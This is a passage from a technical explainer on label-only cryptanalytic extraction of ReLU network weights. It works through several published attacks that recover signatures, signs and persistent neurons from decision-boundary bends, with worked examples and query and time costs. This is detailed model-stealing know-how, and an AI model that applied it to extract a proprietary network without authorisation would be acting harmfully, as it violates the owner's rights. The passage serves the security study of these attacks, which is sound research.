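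Whether this is a practical threat depends on how well label-only attacks work. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. The copies matched the original networks on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The experiments used class labels rather than rounding thresholds, but the geometrical problem is the same for a network with a single output.

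Two-class probabilities lead to the same conclusion, because each rounding threshold for p corresponds to a known logit difference. With four decimals, the rounded output changes from 0.9989 to 0.9990 at p = 0.99895, where the logit difference is 6.858, and from 0.9990 to 0.9991 at p = 0.99905, where it is 6.958. If the two jumps are 0.04 apart in the input, the slope is 0.100/0.04, or about 2.5. An attacker who measures where the output changes therefore avoids the large error at p = 0.999 that comes from treating the rounded probability as exact.

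With three or more classes, every probability depends on all the logits, so the surface on which one probability crosses a threshold is generally curved, even inside a linear region. The attacker can instead ignore the numbers and use the class with the highest probability. The boundary between two top classes is flat inside each linear region, however few decimals the service returns.

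## How can class labels alone reveal the weights?

When a service returns only the name of the top class, the attacker can't measure a slope, because two nearby inputs almost always get the same label, whatever the weights are. Most kinks are invisible too, because the label is the same on both sides. The attacker can detect only the points where the label changes. At these points the two largest logits are equal, which normally happens without a neuron switching.

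An attacker who sees only class labels can still learn the shape of the decision boundary. The boundary is flat inside each linear region, because the logits are affine there, and it generally bends where it crosses a neuron's critical hyperplane. An attacker who finds a bend has therefore found a critical point without seeing any score.

The small network from earlier sections has such a bend:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4) + 10.

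Suppose the service answers A if f is positive and B otherwise. The boundary f = 0 consists of two half-lines, x₁ + x₂ = 1 for x₁ ≤ 0 and 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 5 = 0 for x₁ ≥ 0. They meet at (0, 1), which lies on the first neuron's critical line, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. An input on both a decision boundary and a critical hyperplane is a dual point. Some papers, including *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), call it an intersection point.

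### What labels cannot determine

The second neuron's critical line, x₁ + x₂ + 4 = 0, never meets the boundary, because f is at least 10 everywhere on it. If the owner changed this neuron's bias from 4 to 5 and the output bias from 10 to 12, some scores would change but every label would stay the same, so no label-only attack can locate this critical line. In their 2024 paper on label-only extraction, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot recover a neuron that does not affect the boundary, though they consider this unlikely in normally trained networks. Whole-number scores would reveal more here, because the surface on which the rounded score changes from 12 to 13 crosses the second neuron's critical line and bends there.

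Labels also don't determine the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function to each, changes no label. The definition of success therefore has to be looser, and *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* accepts a copy whose output is c·f for some fixed positive c. With several classes, researchers usually report the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label.

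### The first attack: guessing which neurons are active

That paper's attack, presented at the ASIACRYPT conference in 2024, starts from a network with no hidden layer, f(x) = a·x + b. The attacker moves from a random input until the label changes, then halves the interval to find a boundary point. A small step s₁ along the first coordinate leaves the boundary, and a second binary search finds the step sᵢ along coordinate i that returns to it. Since f is zero at both ends,

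a₁s₁ + aᵢsᵢ = 0,

which gives the ratio of the two weights. On the right half-line of the example, a step of 0.1 along x₁ from (1, 1.8) requires a step of 0.08 along x₂. The ratio a₂/a₁ is therefore −0.1/0.08 = −1.25, as it should be for weights of 4 and −5.

In a network with hidden layers, the same measurement gives the affine function of one linear region, up to a positive factor. That function depends on the activation pattern, the list of neurons that are active in the region. If only one first-layer neuron is active, the later layers only rescale its contribution, so the measured weights are a multiple of that neuron's weights. In the example, only the second neuron is active on the left half-line, so the measured direction is (1, 1), its weight vector. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the attacker needs a boundary point where it is the only active neuron in its layer and every neuron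 in the previous layer is active. A network with n hidden neurons requires n + 1 such points, including one for the output layer.

Labels do not reveal which pattern a point has, so the attacker guesses. The attack collects on the order of 2ⁿ boundary points and tries the possible choices of n + 1 among them, along with one sign guess per layer. It solves for the weights each time and discards candidates that contradict the affine functions or labels measured elsewhere. With k hidden layers, the computation grows as

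n·2^(n² + n + k).

For one hidden layer of 4 neurons this is about 8 million, and for 10 neurons about 3 × 10³⁴. Carlini and colleagues describe this attack as polynomial in queries and exponential in time, but the original paper's estimate of the number of queries, d₀·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε), is also exponential in the number of neurons n. Here d₀ is the number of inputs and ε is the precision of the binary search.

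The experiments used networks with two to four hidden neurons in one or two layers. One network still had 100,489 parameters because it had 25,120 inputs. The researchers also attacked ten classifiers with two hidden neurons, each trained to separate two MNIST digits or two CIFAR-10 classes. At the finer of two search precisions, the worst-case output error ranged from 2⁻²⁰·⁶ to 2⁻¹²·⁰. All the attacks on untrained networks finished within several hours on one processor core.

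The attack is also limited to networks with a single output, and the patterns it needs may not occur, as the paper acknowledges. In the example, the first neuron can never be the only active one on the boundary, because f would then be 10 plus a positive number. In any network with one hidden layer, neuron j can be the only active one at a boundary point only if its outgoing weight and the output bias have opposite signs. The attack needs such a point for every neuron, so it works only if all the outgoing weights have the same sign.

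### Walking to a bend

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues, presented at EUROCRYPT 2025, looks for bends in the decision boundary between classes. It does not need special activation patterns or a network with only one output.

1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and halves the interval between them until they have a precise boundary point.
2. From there the attacker jumps in a random direction and searches back for the boundary. If the second boundary point is on the same flat piece as the first, the line through both lies in the boundary.
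3. The attacker follows this line until the boundary turns away from it. The turning point is a dual point.
4. Beyond the bend, the attacker searches for the boundary again and measures its orientation on both sides.

The attacker can check whether the line still follows the boundary by querying two inputs, one just on each side of the line. Their labels differ as long as the boundary runs between them. In the example, the line from (−2, 3) through (−1, 2) follows the boundary as far as (0, 1). There the boundary turns towards (1, 1.8), while the line continues to (1, 0), where f is 9.

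The orientation of a flat piece is its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. The attacker measures the normal one ratio at a time, as with the weights of a network with no hidden layer. This takes d₀ − 1 binary searches for d₀ inputs.

### From two bends to one neuron

Consider a dual point of a first-layer neuron with weight vector w. Let v_off be the gradient of the difference between the two top logits on the neuron's inactive side. On the active side the neuron contributes as well, so the gradient is

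v_on = v_off + βw,

where β is the neuron's effect on the logit difference. With exact outputs, the attacker subtracts the two gradients and obtains a multiple of w. With labels, they can measure the directions of v_on and v_off, which are the normals of the two flat pieces, but not their lengths, so they can't subtract them. They learn only that w is some combination of the two normals and therefore lies in the plane the normals span.

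A second dual point of the same neuron gives a second plane, and w must lie in both. Suppose a network has three inputs and the attacker measures these normals:

| Dual point | Normals on the two sides | Plane they span |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (3, −1, 1) | second entry = −(third entry) |
| (0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | first entry = 2·(third entry) |

Only multiples of (2, −1, 1) satisfy both conditions, so this is the neuron's weight vector up to scale. Measuring (3, −1, 1) as (1, −⅓, ⅓) would have given the same plane and therefore the same result. The weighted sum is zero at the first dual point, so 2·1 − 3 + 0 + b = 0 and the bias is 1.

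This calculation fails for the network with two inputs because two different normals span the whole plane, so they rule out no direction for the neuron's weights. The boundary has a single bend, and a neuron whose critical line passes through (0, 1) at another angle can produce the same labels. To recover a neuron, the attacker must find places where the boundary crosses its critical hyperplane in different orientations, usually because other neurons have switched on or off between those places.

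### Sorting the bends by neuron

The attacker does not know in advance which dual points belong to the same neuron, so Carlini and colleagues compare their dual spaces. The dual space at a bend is the set of directions that stay on both flat pieces, like the crease in a folded sheet. With d₀ inputs, it has d₀ − 2 dimensions and lies inside the neuron's critical hyperplane, which has d₀ − 1. Two dual spaces from the same first-layer neuron therefore span at most d₀ − 1 dimensions together, while two from different neurons normally span all d₀. For a network with 784 inputs, the attacker checks whether the combined directions have rank 783 or 784.

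With three inputs, each dual space is a line, and two directions cannot span three dimensions, so the test must also include the direction from one dual point to the other. In the example, the creases run along (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −2), and the dual points differ by (1, 1, −1), the sum of those directions. The rank is therefore 2, so one plane contains both creases. If the second dual point had been (0, 2, 2), the difference would have been (1, 1, −2), the rank would have been 3, and the points would have belonged to different neurons.

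Measured directions always contain some error, so the program calculates singular values, which measure how far a set of directions is from lying in fewer dimensions. If the smallest is almost zero, the program counts the two points as a match. Carlini and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as an example rate of false matches. A million dual points form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so that rate would produce around 500,000 false matches, and each point would be in one on average. The attack therefore looks for groups in which every point matches every other. Points from deeper neurons mostly remain unmatched, because their critical hyperplanes bend from one region to the next.

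Comparing all pairs is slow. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes time on the order of n²d³ for n dual points and a layer with d inputs, and they propose an algebraic method to avoid this bottleneck.

The boundary itself can produce another kind of false match. Two neighbouring bends share the flat piece between them, so their planes meet in that piece's normal. The pair passes the rank test, but this normal is not a neuron's weight vector. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* describes this problem for deeper layers as well. Its attack compares each candidate with the measured normals and checks whether the boundary bends where the candidate neuron should switch.

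### Deeper layers and partial dual spaces

Once the attacker knows the first layer, including the signs, they can repeat the procedure on the second. They discard dual points at which a known neuron's weighted sum is zero. For each remaining dual point, they calculate the first layer's outputs h and use the known weights to convert the directions of the dual space into changes in h. A second-layer neuron switches where w·h + b = 0, so its critical hyperplane is flat in the space of h.

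The outputs of inactive neurons stay at zero near the dual point, so the converted directions form only a partial dual space. Two partial dual spaces may fail to span the whole layer even if they come from different neurons. The attack therefore compares the rank with ν, the number of neurons in the previous layer that are active at one or both points, and counts a rank below ν as a match. In a layer of 256 neurons, if half are active at each point and the two halves are independent, ν is about 192.

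This test may require the attacker to move in more independent directions than are available. In the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, an attacker could change the outputs of the second hidden layer in only 80 independent directions on average. Each partial dual space then has about 78 dimensions, and two of them plus the direction between the points give a rank of at most 157. If ν is 192, every pair passes, even if its points belong to different neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* calls the test necessary but not sufficient, and reports that points from different neurons pass it in deeper layers.

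A group of matching points determines only the weights from previous-layer neurons that are active at one or more of the points. If each of 256 neurons is active at half of the points, m points miss 256/2ᵐ neurons on average, which is one neuron after 8 points and less than a hundredth of a neuron after 15. The number of points needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the layer's width. This estimate is far too low when some neurons are rarely active. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and colleagues found that later layers can require millions of dual points in total.

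With enough points, the attacker collects the converted directions and the differences between the points' hidden values. If these vectors have rank one less than the width of the previous layer, only one direction is perpendicular to all of them. That direction is the neuron's weight vector w, up to a multiplier. The bias is −w·h, where h is the vector of hidden values at any of the points.

### Finding the active side by distance

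The signature still does not determine which side of the bend is active. With exact outputs, the wiggle test compares how much the output changes on each side. Labels alone don't show that change, so Carlini and colleagues instead use a distance that can be measured from labels.

As with the wiggle, a well-chosen step can change the target neuron's weighted sum by ε and those of the other neurons in its layer by a combined length of about ε. On the inactive side, only the other neurons' changes reach later layers. On the active side, the target's change does too, which raises the total length to about √2·ε. Weighted sums in later layers should then change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, although the measured average was closer to 1.2. At speed 1.2, a later neuron whose weighted sum is 0.6 away from zero switches after a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.6 at speed 1. Flat pieces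 of the boundary therefore tend to be shorter on the active side.

The attacker starts at a dual point and walks both ways along the boundary, in the direction that changes the target neuron most while staying on the flat piece. When the boundary bends, they use the weights recovered so far to check whether a neuron in the target layer or an earlier one caused it. If so, they either give up on this dual point or measure the new normal, correct the direction and continue, adding up the distances. Each walk ends at a bend that no known neuron explains, which a later neuron must have caused. The side with the shorter walk gets a vote as the target neuron's active side.

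The last hidden layer has no later neurons for the attacker to use, so the attacker instead follows the boundary between two classes until it meets the boundary of a third. This is impossible in a two-class network.

A single vote may be only slightly better than a coin toss. The earlier bound on wrong majorities, known as Hoeffding's inequality, applies here too. If the votes are independent and each is right with probability ½ + γ, keeping the chance of a wrong majority below α requires

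N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2γ²).

| Chance that one vote is right | Votes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 70% | 58 |
| 65% | 103 |
| 55% | 922 |
| 53% | 2,559 |

If each vote is correct 55% of the time, an attacker needs roughly 1,000 votes to determine one neuron's sign with 99% confidence. Across 256 neurons, a 1% error rate still means two or three wrong signs, and one is enough to disrupt the next layer. Reducing the chance of any error in the layer to 1% takes about 2,030 votes per neuron.

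Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, measured the votes on a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers, using ten neurons per layer and 1,000 dual points per neuron. In each layer, an average of 53% to 57% of votes were correct. Walks in deeper layers ran into more bends from known neurons, about 12 per dual point in the fourth layer compared with 1 in the first. Only 3.2% of dual points in the fourth layer produced a vote, so getting 922 votes there would take about 29,000 dual points.

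Tang and colleagues' result for the first layer was 54%, while Carlini and colleagues reported 100% on a network of the same architecture. The direction of the walk probably explains the difference. When a network has more inputs than first-layer neurons, an attacker can change the target neuron's weighted sum while keeping all the others in that layer fixed. Then no later neuron switches while the target is inactive. Tang and colleagues instead walked along the target's weight vector, adjusted to stay on the boundary, which generally changes the other neurons' sums too.

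### Finding the active side from the normals

Two papers from September 2026 avoid the walk. Both use the normals that the attacker has already measured to find the signatures.

Since v_on = v_off + βw, the two vectors have the same component perpendicular to w, so the longer one must point closer to the direction of w or −w. The attacker cannot see the lengths but can calculate the angles, and can therefore tell which vector is longer. In the example with three inputs, the cosines of the angles with (2, −1, 1) are as follows.

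| Dual point | First normal | Second normal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2, 1) | −0.41 | 0.91 |

At both points, the second normal has the larger absolute cosine, so both votes go to that side. If the recovered signature gives a positive weighted sum on that side, the signature has the right sign.

These votes can be wrong for the same reason as those of the wiggle. If N is the component of v_off along w and S is the amount the target adds to it, then

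|v_on|² − |v_off|² = S² + 2SN,

which is the same expression as for the wiggle on exact outputs. The label-only attacker has therefore recovered much the same statistical signal without seeing any logits, whereas the distance to the next bend is a much weaker substitute for it.

Tang and colleagues base their votes on this difference in length. In the deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, about 70% of their votes were correct, compared with about 53% for the distance method. Every dual point with two measured normals produced a vote. By the bound above, the higher accuracy reduces the number of votes needed from more than 2,500 to about 60.

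*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* likewise compares cosines across many dual points. In an idealised model, the cosine has variance 1/r on the inactive side and 1/r + 1/m on the active side, where r is the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the layer's inputs and m is the number of active neurons in that layer. With r = m = 64, the cosine's typical size is 0.125 on the inactive side and 0.177 on the active side.

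The simple version of this test soon fails in deeper layers and does poorly on trained networks, where the earlier layers distort the angles and many neurons have similar weights. The paper corrects for the distortion by converting the normals back to the layer's own inputs, and for the similar weights by reducing the influence of directions in which many other neurons' weights already point. With these corrections and 50 dual points per neuron, the test found 506 of 510 signs correctly in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. This count excludes neurons that were always or never active.

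For some layers the attacker can find the signs by solving a system of equations, as with exact outputs, instead of by voting. A measured normal is a weighted combination of the signatures, and its unknown overall scale does not affect which coefficients are zero. In the two-input example, the normal on the left half-line is (1, 1). Writing it as c₁(1, −½) + c₂(1, 1) gives c₁ = 0, so the first neuron is inactive there. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) presents a label-only attack of polynomial complexity for networks whose layers shrink. Like the corresponding method for exact outputs, its sign recovery typically works only in the first hidden layer unless the network shrinks enough. Tang and colleagues extend it to deeper layers by using their most confident votes to remove unknowns from the equations. Given the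 earlier layers and the signatures, this combined method found all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in an MNIST network. For the CIFAR-10 network, they calculated the normals directly from the weights instead of measuring them through labels.

### Input digits in place of output digits

An attacker who sees only class labels can locate points on the decision boundary by binary search, the same method used to find the jumps of a rounded score. Each query adds about one bit of precision to a point's position, whereas a query that returns exact outputs gives many digits.

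The accuracy of the recovered weights then depends on how finely the attacker can specify inputs. If the position of each boundary point is uncertain by ε and the attacker steps a distance t along the flat piece, the error in a ratio of two entries of the normal is roughly 2ε/t. For ε = 10⁻¹² and t = 0.001, this is 2 × 10⁻⁹. Here ε replaces the rounding step s from the error budget for rounded scores. The attacker chooses ε, so the owner can no longer limit the attack's accuracy by making s larger.

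Extra precision requires relatively few extra queries. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* reports that, for a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden neurons, tightening ε from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ raised the number of queries by 14%, from about 10.5 million to 12 million. The bound on the output error fell almost a thousandfold, from 0.07 to 0.00008.

The attack needs many queries mainly because it repeats the search for every input coordinate. With 3,072 inputs and 40 queries per search, measuring the two normals at a single dual point takes about 246,000 queries. Walking adds more, because a small error in the normal can look like a bend. Small steps use many queries, but large ones may skip a bend. Just after a bend, the old and new pieces are so close together that the new normal is hard to measure.

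The service must also accept inputs with this many digits, and the network must compute accurately enough for the label to change in the right place. If arithmetic errors shift the logit difference by η, and the logit difference has slope g along the search, the label changes about η/g away from the true boundary. Halving the search interval further cannot remove that error. The attack therefore depends on high-precision arithmetic inside the network, even though the attacker sees only labels.

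## Does the label-only attack work end to end, and is it polynomial?

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues tested their label-only attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden neurons in four layers (256, 256, 256 and 64), ten outputs and 935,370 parameters. The classifier labels 52% of the test images correctly, which is normal for such a plain design. On a 256-core computer with graphics processors, the attack recovered the signatures in about 16 hours, usually to at least 18 bits (an error of about four parts in a million). It also found every sign, in an estimated 8.5 hours. The earlier label-only attack, which guesses the signs, would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

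The researchers tested the attack's stages separately, not end to end, and gave each stage information that a real attacker would have to obtain from labels.

| Task | Attacker who sees only labels | CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating hidden values | Uses the weights extracted so far, with their errors | Used the true weights of all earlier layers |
| Measuring normals for the signatures | Searches along every input coordinate | Calculated gradients directly from the network |
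| Sorting dual points by neuron | Compares them in pairs | Left the time for this out of the total |
| Preparing to find the signs | Finds dual points and measures their normals | Started with dual points and normals already supplied |

Carlini and colleagues state all of this and leave a complete attack to future work. The experiment shows that each stage works when its inputs are correct, but not that the stages work in sequence, because errors in one layer never reached the next. The 18-bit figure therefore describes how precisely the method recovers a layer when everything before it is exact.

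Calculating the gradients directly also saved many queries. The saving grows with the number of inputs, although Carlini and colleagues call it a constant factor. Finding the two normals at each dual point would take about 246,000 queries, or about 250 billion for a million dual points.

### The output layer

Canales-Martínez and Santos point out that the 2024 attack cannot recover 650 of the 935,370 parameters. These are in the output layer, which has no ReLUs and therefore no critical hyperplanes. Canales-Martínez and Santos supply a method for this layer and faster methods for layers narrower than the one before, and they tested both on CIFAR-10 networks. A complete attack that combines their methods with the 2024 ones remains polynomial.

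Recovering this last layer is a much easier problem than recovering a hidden one. Once the attacker can calculate the last hidden values h, every point on the boundary between classes i and j satisfies

(aᵢ − aⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of class i. Enough boundary points determine the difference between the two classes' weights, up to a positive factor. Comparing several pairs of classes then generally fixes the factors relative to each other.

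### A complete run on an artificial network

Carlini and colleagues later updated their paper with a complete label-only attack. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the target is an untrained network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. The researchers made the hidden layers' weight matrices orthogonal and adjusted the biases so that each hidden neuron is active on about half of the sampled inputs.

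These choices make the signs much easier to find. The program looks for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is active. At these points, an orthogonal network passes a small input change to the target layer without distorting it or losing any direction. The attacker can walk along the boundary on the target neuron's inactive side without changing anything in later layers. If a later neuron switches before an earlier one, the attacker must be on the active side. Points where all earlier neurons are active are generally hard to find in a trained network. The updated paper still tests the CIFAR-10 network with access to its internal values, so the test on the artificial network shows that the stages can work in sequence but provides little evidence about trained networks.

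### The cost of sorting

Carlini and colleagues expected that sorting a million dual points by comparing pairs would take weeks. Chen and colleagues measured about 2.3 seconds per first-layer comparison on a network with the same architecture. At that speed, sorting 100,000 dual points would take roughly 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Even if the work were divided perfectly among 256 processors, it would take more than four months.

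The comparison is slow because it calculates the rank of about 2d vectors for a layer with d inputs. Chen and colleagues' first method uses only the four normals at the two dual points. If both points belong to the same neuron, its weight vector lies in the plane spanned by each point's two normals, so the four normals together span at most three dimensions. If the points belong to different neurons, the four normals usually span four dimensions.

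The second method estimates the neuron's weight vector from each dual point separately. Two points match if their estimates point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. Checking a pair takes only d multiplications. Chen and colleagues base this on two observations: random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, and trained neurons tend to respond to different features. However, Foerster and colleagues found neurons with very similar weights in trained networks, and this test could confuse them. Chen and colleagues suggest using both methods together for robustness.

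For n dual points, the average amount of computation falls from on the order of n²d³ to nd³. The table gives times for recovering signatures, and those for the original method are estimates except in the first row.

| Network and layer | Neurons recovered | New methods | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 inputs, four layers of 64: first layer | 64 of 64 | 0.05 hours | 0.92 hours |
| Same network: second layer | 64 of 64 | 4.2 hours | 1,479 hours |
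| Same network: third layer | 26 of 64 | 6.6 hours | 1,080 hours |
| CIFAR-10 architecture: first layer | 256 of 256 | 6.4 hours | 826,000 hours |
| CIFAR-10 architecture: second layer | 238 of 256 | 4.2 hours | 93,600 hours |

For the smaller network, trained on MNIST, the researchers used labels alone to find the dual points, sort them and calculate the signatures. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. For the larger network, they used its gradients to find the dual points. Sorting is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but finding the dual points still takes a very large number of queries.

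### When wrong signs bring back exponential search

The 2024 method for finding signs runs in polynomial time, but it may return wrong signs. An attacker can try every combination of the doubtful signs, as Foerster and colleagues did, but this is feasible only if the wrong signs are among those with the lowest confidence.

Tang and colleagues found that wrong signs are often not limited to the neurons with the lowest confidence. They combined the 2024 voting method with a system of equations, then ranked the neurons in each layer by confidence. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, the most confident wrong sign ranked 13th. To be sure of correcting it, the attacker would have to try both signs for neurons 13 to 64, or 2⁵² combinations. In an MNIST network, a wrong sign ranked 15th of 96, which would require 2⁸² combinations. The method got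 469 of 512 signs right in the CIFAR-10 network and 296 of 320 in the MNIST network.

Voting with the normals instead puts most of the errors near the bottom of the ranking. The worst cases in these networks would require trying 2¹⁵ and 2²⁹ combinations. Adding the equations removed every error. This combined method took 28 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and 39 minutes for the MNIST network, where it used about 440 million queries.

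The confidence levels in the 2024 experiment suggest that it had little margin, so its perfect result need not conflict with these failures. For six neurons in the second layer and seven in the third, confidence stayed at 75% or below, so Carlini and colleagues ran the votes again on new dual points. Even then, the least certain neuron in the second layer reached only 86%, which corresponds to a majority of about 53% with 1,000 votes. Average confidence was 99.4% in the second layer and 99.5% in the third. If these were exact probabilities, one or two wrong signs in each layer would have been normal. The confidence formula is conservative, so the lack of errors is not surprising, but a deeper network could easily produce some.

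### Neurons that almost never switch

All these methods need dual points for every neuron. Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo question whether an attacker can find these points in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (first posted in October 2025 and published in revised form in 2026). Some neurons, which they call persistent, are active on all or nearly all inputs the attacker can reach. Neurons that are always inactive are called dead.

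Persistent and dead neurons can both occur because ReLU outputs are never negative. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes the weighted sum h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 from first-layer outputs h₁ and h₂. This sum is at least 1 for every input, so the neuron is persistent. If all the signs were reversed, the sum would be at most −1 and the neuron would be dead. In the first layer, neither kind can occur if the service accepts all real inputs, since every hyperplane then has inputs on both sides. In deeper layers, a neuron's critical hyperplane may lie entirely outside the region that inputs can reach, or cross only a tiny part of it.

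Ito, Miura and Todo tested trained networks with high accuracy and found neurons that stayed in the same state through many queries. For certain neurons, the number of queries needed to observe a switch grew exponentially with depth. If a neuron is inactive on a fraction p of inputs, an attacker needs about 1/p random inputs to find one that makes it inactive. If p shrinks tenfold with each layer, that number grows tenfold with each layer. The task is even harder for an attacker who sees only labels, because the switch has to happen on a decision boundary.

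Others had noticed such neurons but not treated them as a serious problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues mentioned the possibility but found none in their network, and Carlini and colleagues considered them rare. Liu and colleagues saw nearly persistent neurons but thought the attacker didn't need to identify them individually, since the attacker can account for their effect when recovering the final layer.

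### Why a persistent neuron cannot be ignored

A dead neuron always outputs zero, so leaving it out does no harm. A persistent neuron's output varies with the input, and the next layer depends on it. Call the persistent neuron from the example p, so that p = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1, and add an ordinary neuron to its layer, q = max(0, h₁ − h₂). Suppose a third-layer neuron has the weighted sum

3q − 2p + 6.

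The attacker knows the first layer and q but has found no dual points for p. They do find these critical points of the third-layer neuron:

| h₁ | h₂ | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If the attacker leaves out p, they look for a weight w and a bias b with wq + b = 0 at all three points. The first point gives b = 0 and the third gives w = 0, so the neuron seems not to exist.

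Treating p as a constant does not help either. It is 3 at the first point and 6 at the third, so any constant is wrong by at least 1.5 at one of them. The third-layer neuron multiplies that error by 2. More queries or more precise arithmetic would not reduce it, because the missing part changes from input to input. In a wide layer one neuron may matter less, but Ito, Miura and Todo show that the error is still not negligible and prevents the attack from proceeding correctly.

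### Recovering the neuron through the next layer

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a ReLU has no effect on a neuron that is always active. The attacker can therefore replace p by its weighted sum. In the example, the third-layer neuron's weighted sum becomes

3q − 2(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) + 6 = 3q − 2h₁ − 4h₂ + 4.

This is an affine function of q, h₁ and h₂. The attacker knows all three values at every critical point, so they look for numbers c₀, c₁, c₂ and b such that c₀q + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + b = 0. The three points in the table give

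c₂ + b = 0

0.4c₁ + 0.8c₂ + b = 0

2c₀ + 3c₁ + c₂ + b = 0.

The solutions are the multiples of (3, −2, −4, 4), which is correct up to the usual unknown scale. The attacker can check this at a fourth critical point, h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 2, where q = 8 and the sum is 24 − 20 − 8 + 4 = 0.

The pair (−2, −4) is the persistent neuron's weight vector (1, 2) multiplied by −2, the weight connecting that neuron to one in the third layer. Every other neuron in the third layer gives another multiple of (1, 2). With several persistent neurons, the vectors are longer and generally span as many dimensions as there are persistent neurons, so the attacker can count these neurons. The attacker cannot separate the individual neurons, but any set of weights with the same combined effect computes the same function.

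The bias of p remains unknown too. A bias of 1 for p and 6 for the third-layer neuron gives the same sum as biases of 0 and 4, and the difference would matter only if p switched off. The copy is therefore equivalent to the original only as long as the neurons classified as persistent or dead stay in those states. Ito, Miura and Todo argue that the chance of a change is exponentially small, so the outputs are identical with overwhelming probability. Their argument applies to typical inputs. Someone who knew the original weights could look for an input where one of these neurons does switch, and the copy might be wrong there.

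It is less clear how often trained networks contain persistent neurons. In a later study of an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the same researchers excluded only 2 of the 512 neurons in layers 2 to 5 because they were persistent or dead. They found no persistent neurons in four narrower networks.

### Complete attacks on trained networks

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes the first complete label-only attack on trained ReLU networks with many layers. Its targets were those four networks, each with 784 inputs, four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and ten outputs. The paper makes the usual assumptions about the attacker.

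| Network | Dual points | Queries | Time for signatures | Hidden neurons recovered | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 25 s | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 2 min 32 s | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| MNIST, six layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 1 h 6 min | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 47 min | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

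(Fashion-MNIST is a set of small clothing images. The neurons not recovered were dead or active on at most 1% of random inputs.)

The attack finds the signs by comparing normals, which needs no extra queries. In the four-layer networks, this comparison took less than two minutes. Walking along the boundary would have been far less reliable with so few points. In the network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, walking from 50 dual points per neuron got 337 of 510 signs right, none with high confidence, while comparing normals got 506 right.

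In a complete attack, the recovered weights are slightly wrong, so the signs need a further check. With the right signs, every measured normal is a combination of the signatures of active neurons. The program counts how many normals violate this condition, then repeatedly makes the sign flip that reduces the count most.

Weights can also be missing if a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at all the target neuron's dual points. The program first tries up to 16 starting points, moving from each along the intersection of the target's critical hyperplane and the decision boundary towards inputs that activate the previous neuron. If no suitable point exists, cross-layer extraction can still supply the weight. In the earlier example, an attacker who already knew that the first weight of p was 1 could divide −2 by 1 to get the connecting weight, −2, then divide −4 by −2 to get the missing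 second weight, 2.

The times in the table are short because they exclude the search for dual points, which accounts for nearly all the queries. Each dual point took about 265,000 queries. At 40 queries per search, measuring its two normals should take only about 63,000, so the rest were presumably used to find the point and measure it precisely enough. The later stages added at most about 13 million queries in any one layer.

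With each hidden neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1, the largest error in the copies' weights was less than 10⁻⁵. The 1.5% disagreement on the first network is therefore puzzling. Ito, Miura and Todo suggest numerical errors and unrecovered neurons as possible causes, but they recovered all 64 hidden neurons in this network. Errors in the biases or the output layer could be responsible, since the 10⁻⁵ bound covers only the hidden neurons' weights.

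The agreement figures also come from 100,000 random inputs, with every coordinate drawn from a normal distribution. These inputs look nothing like handwritten digits or clothing, so agreement on real images could be higher or lower. Even so, the attack answers the main doubt about the 2024 experiment by showing that labels alone are enough to extract small trained networks layer by layer, using the attacker's own results for the earlier layers.

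### In what sense is the attack polynomial?

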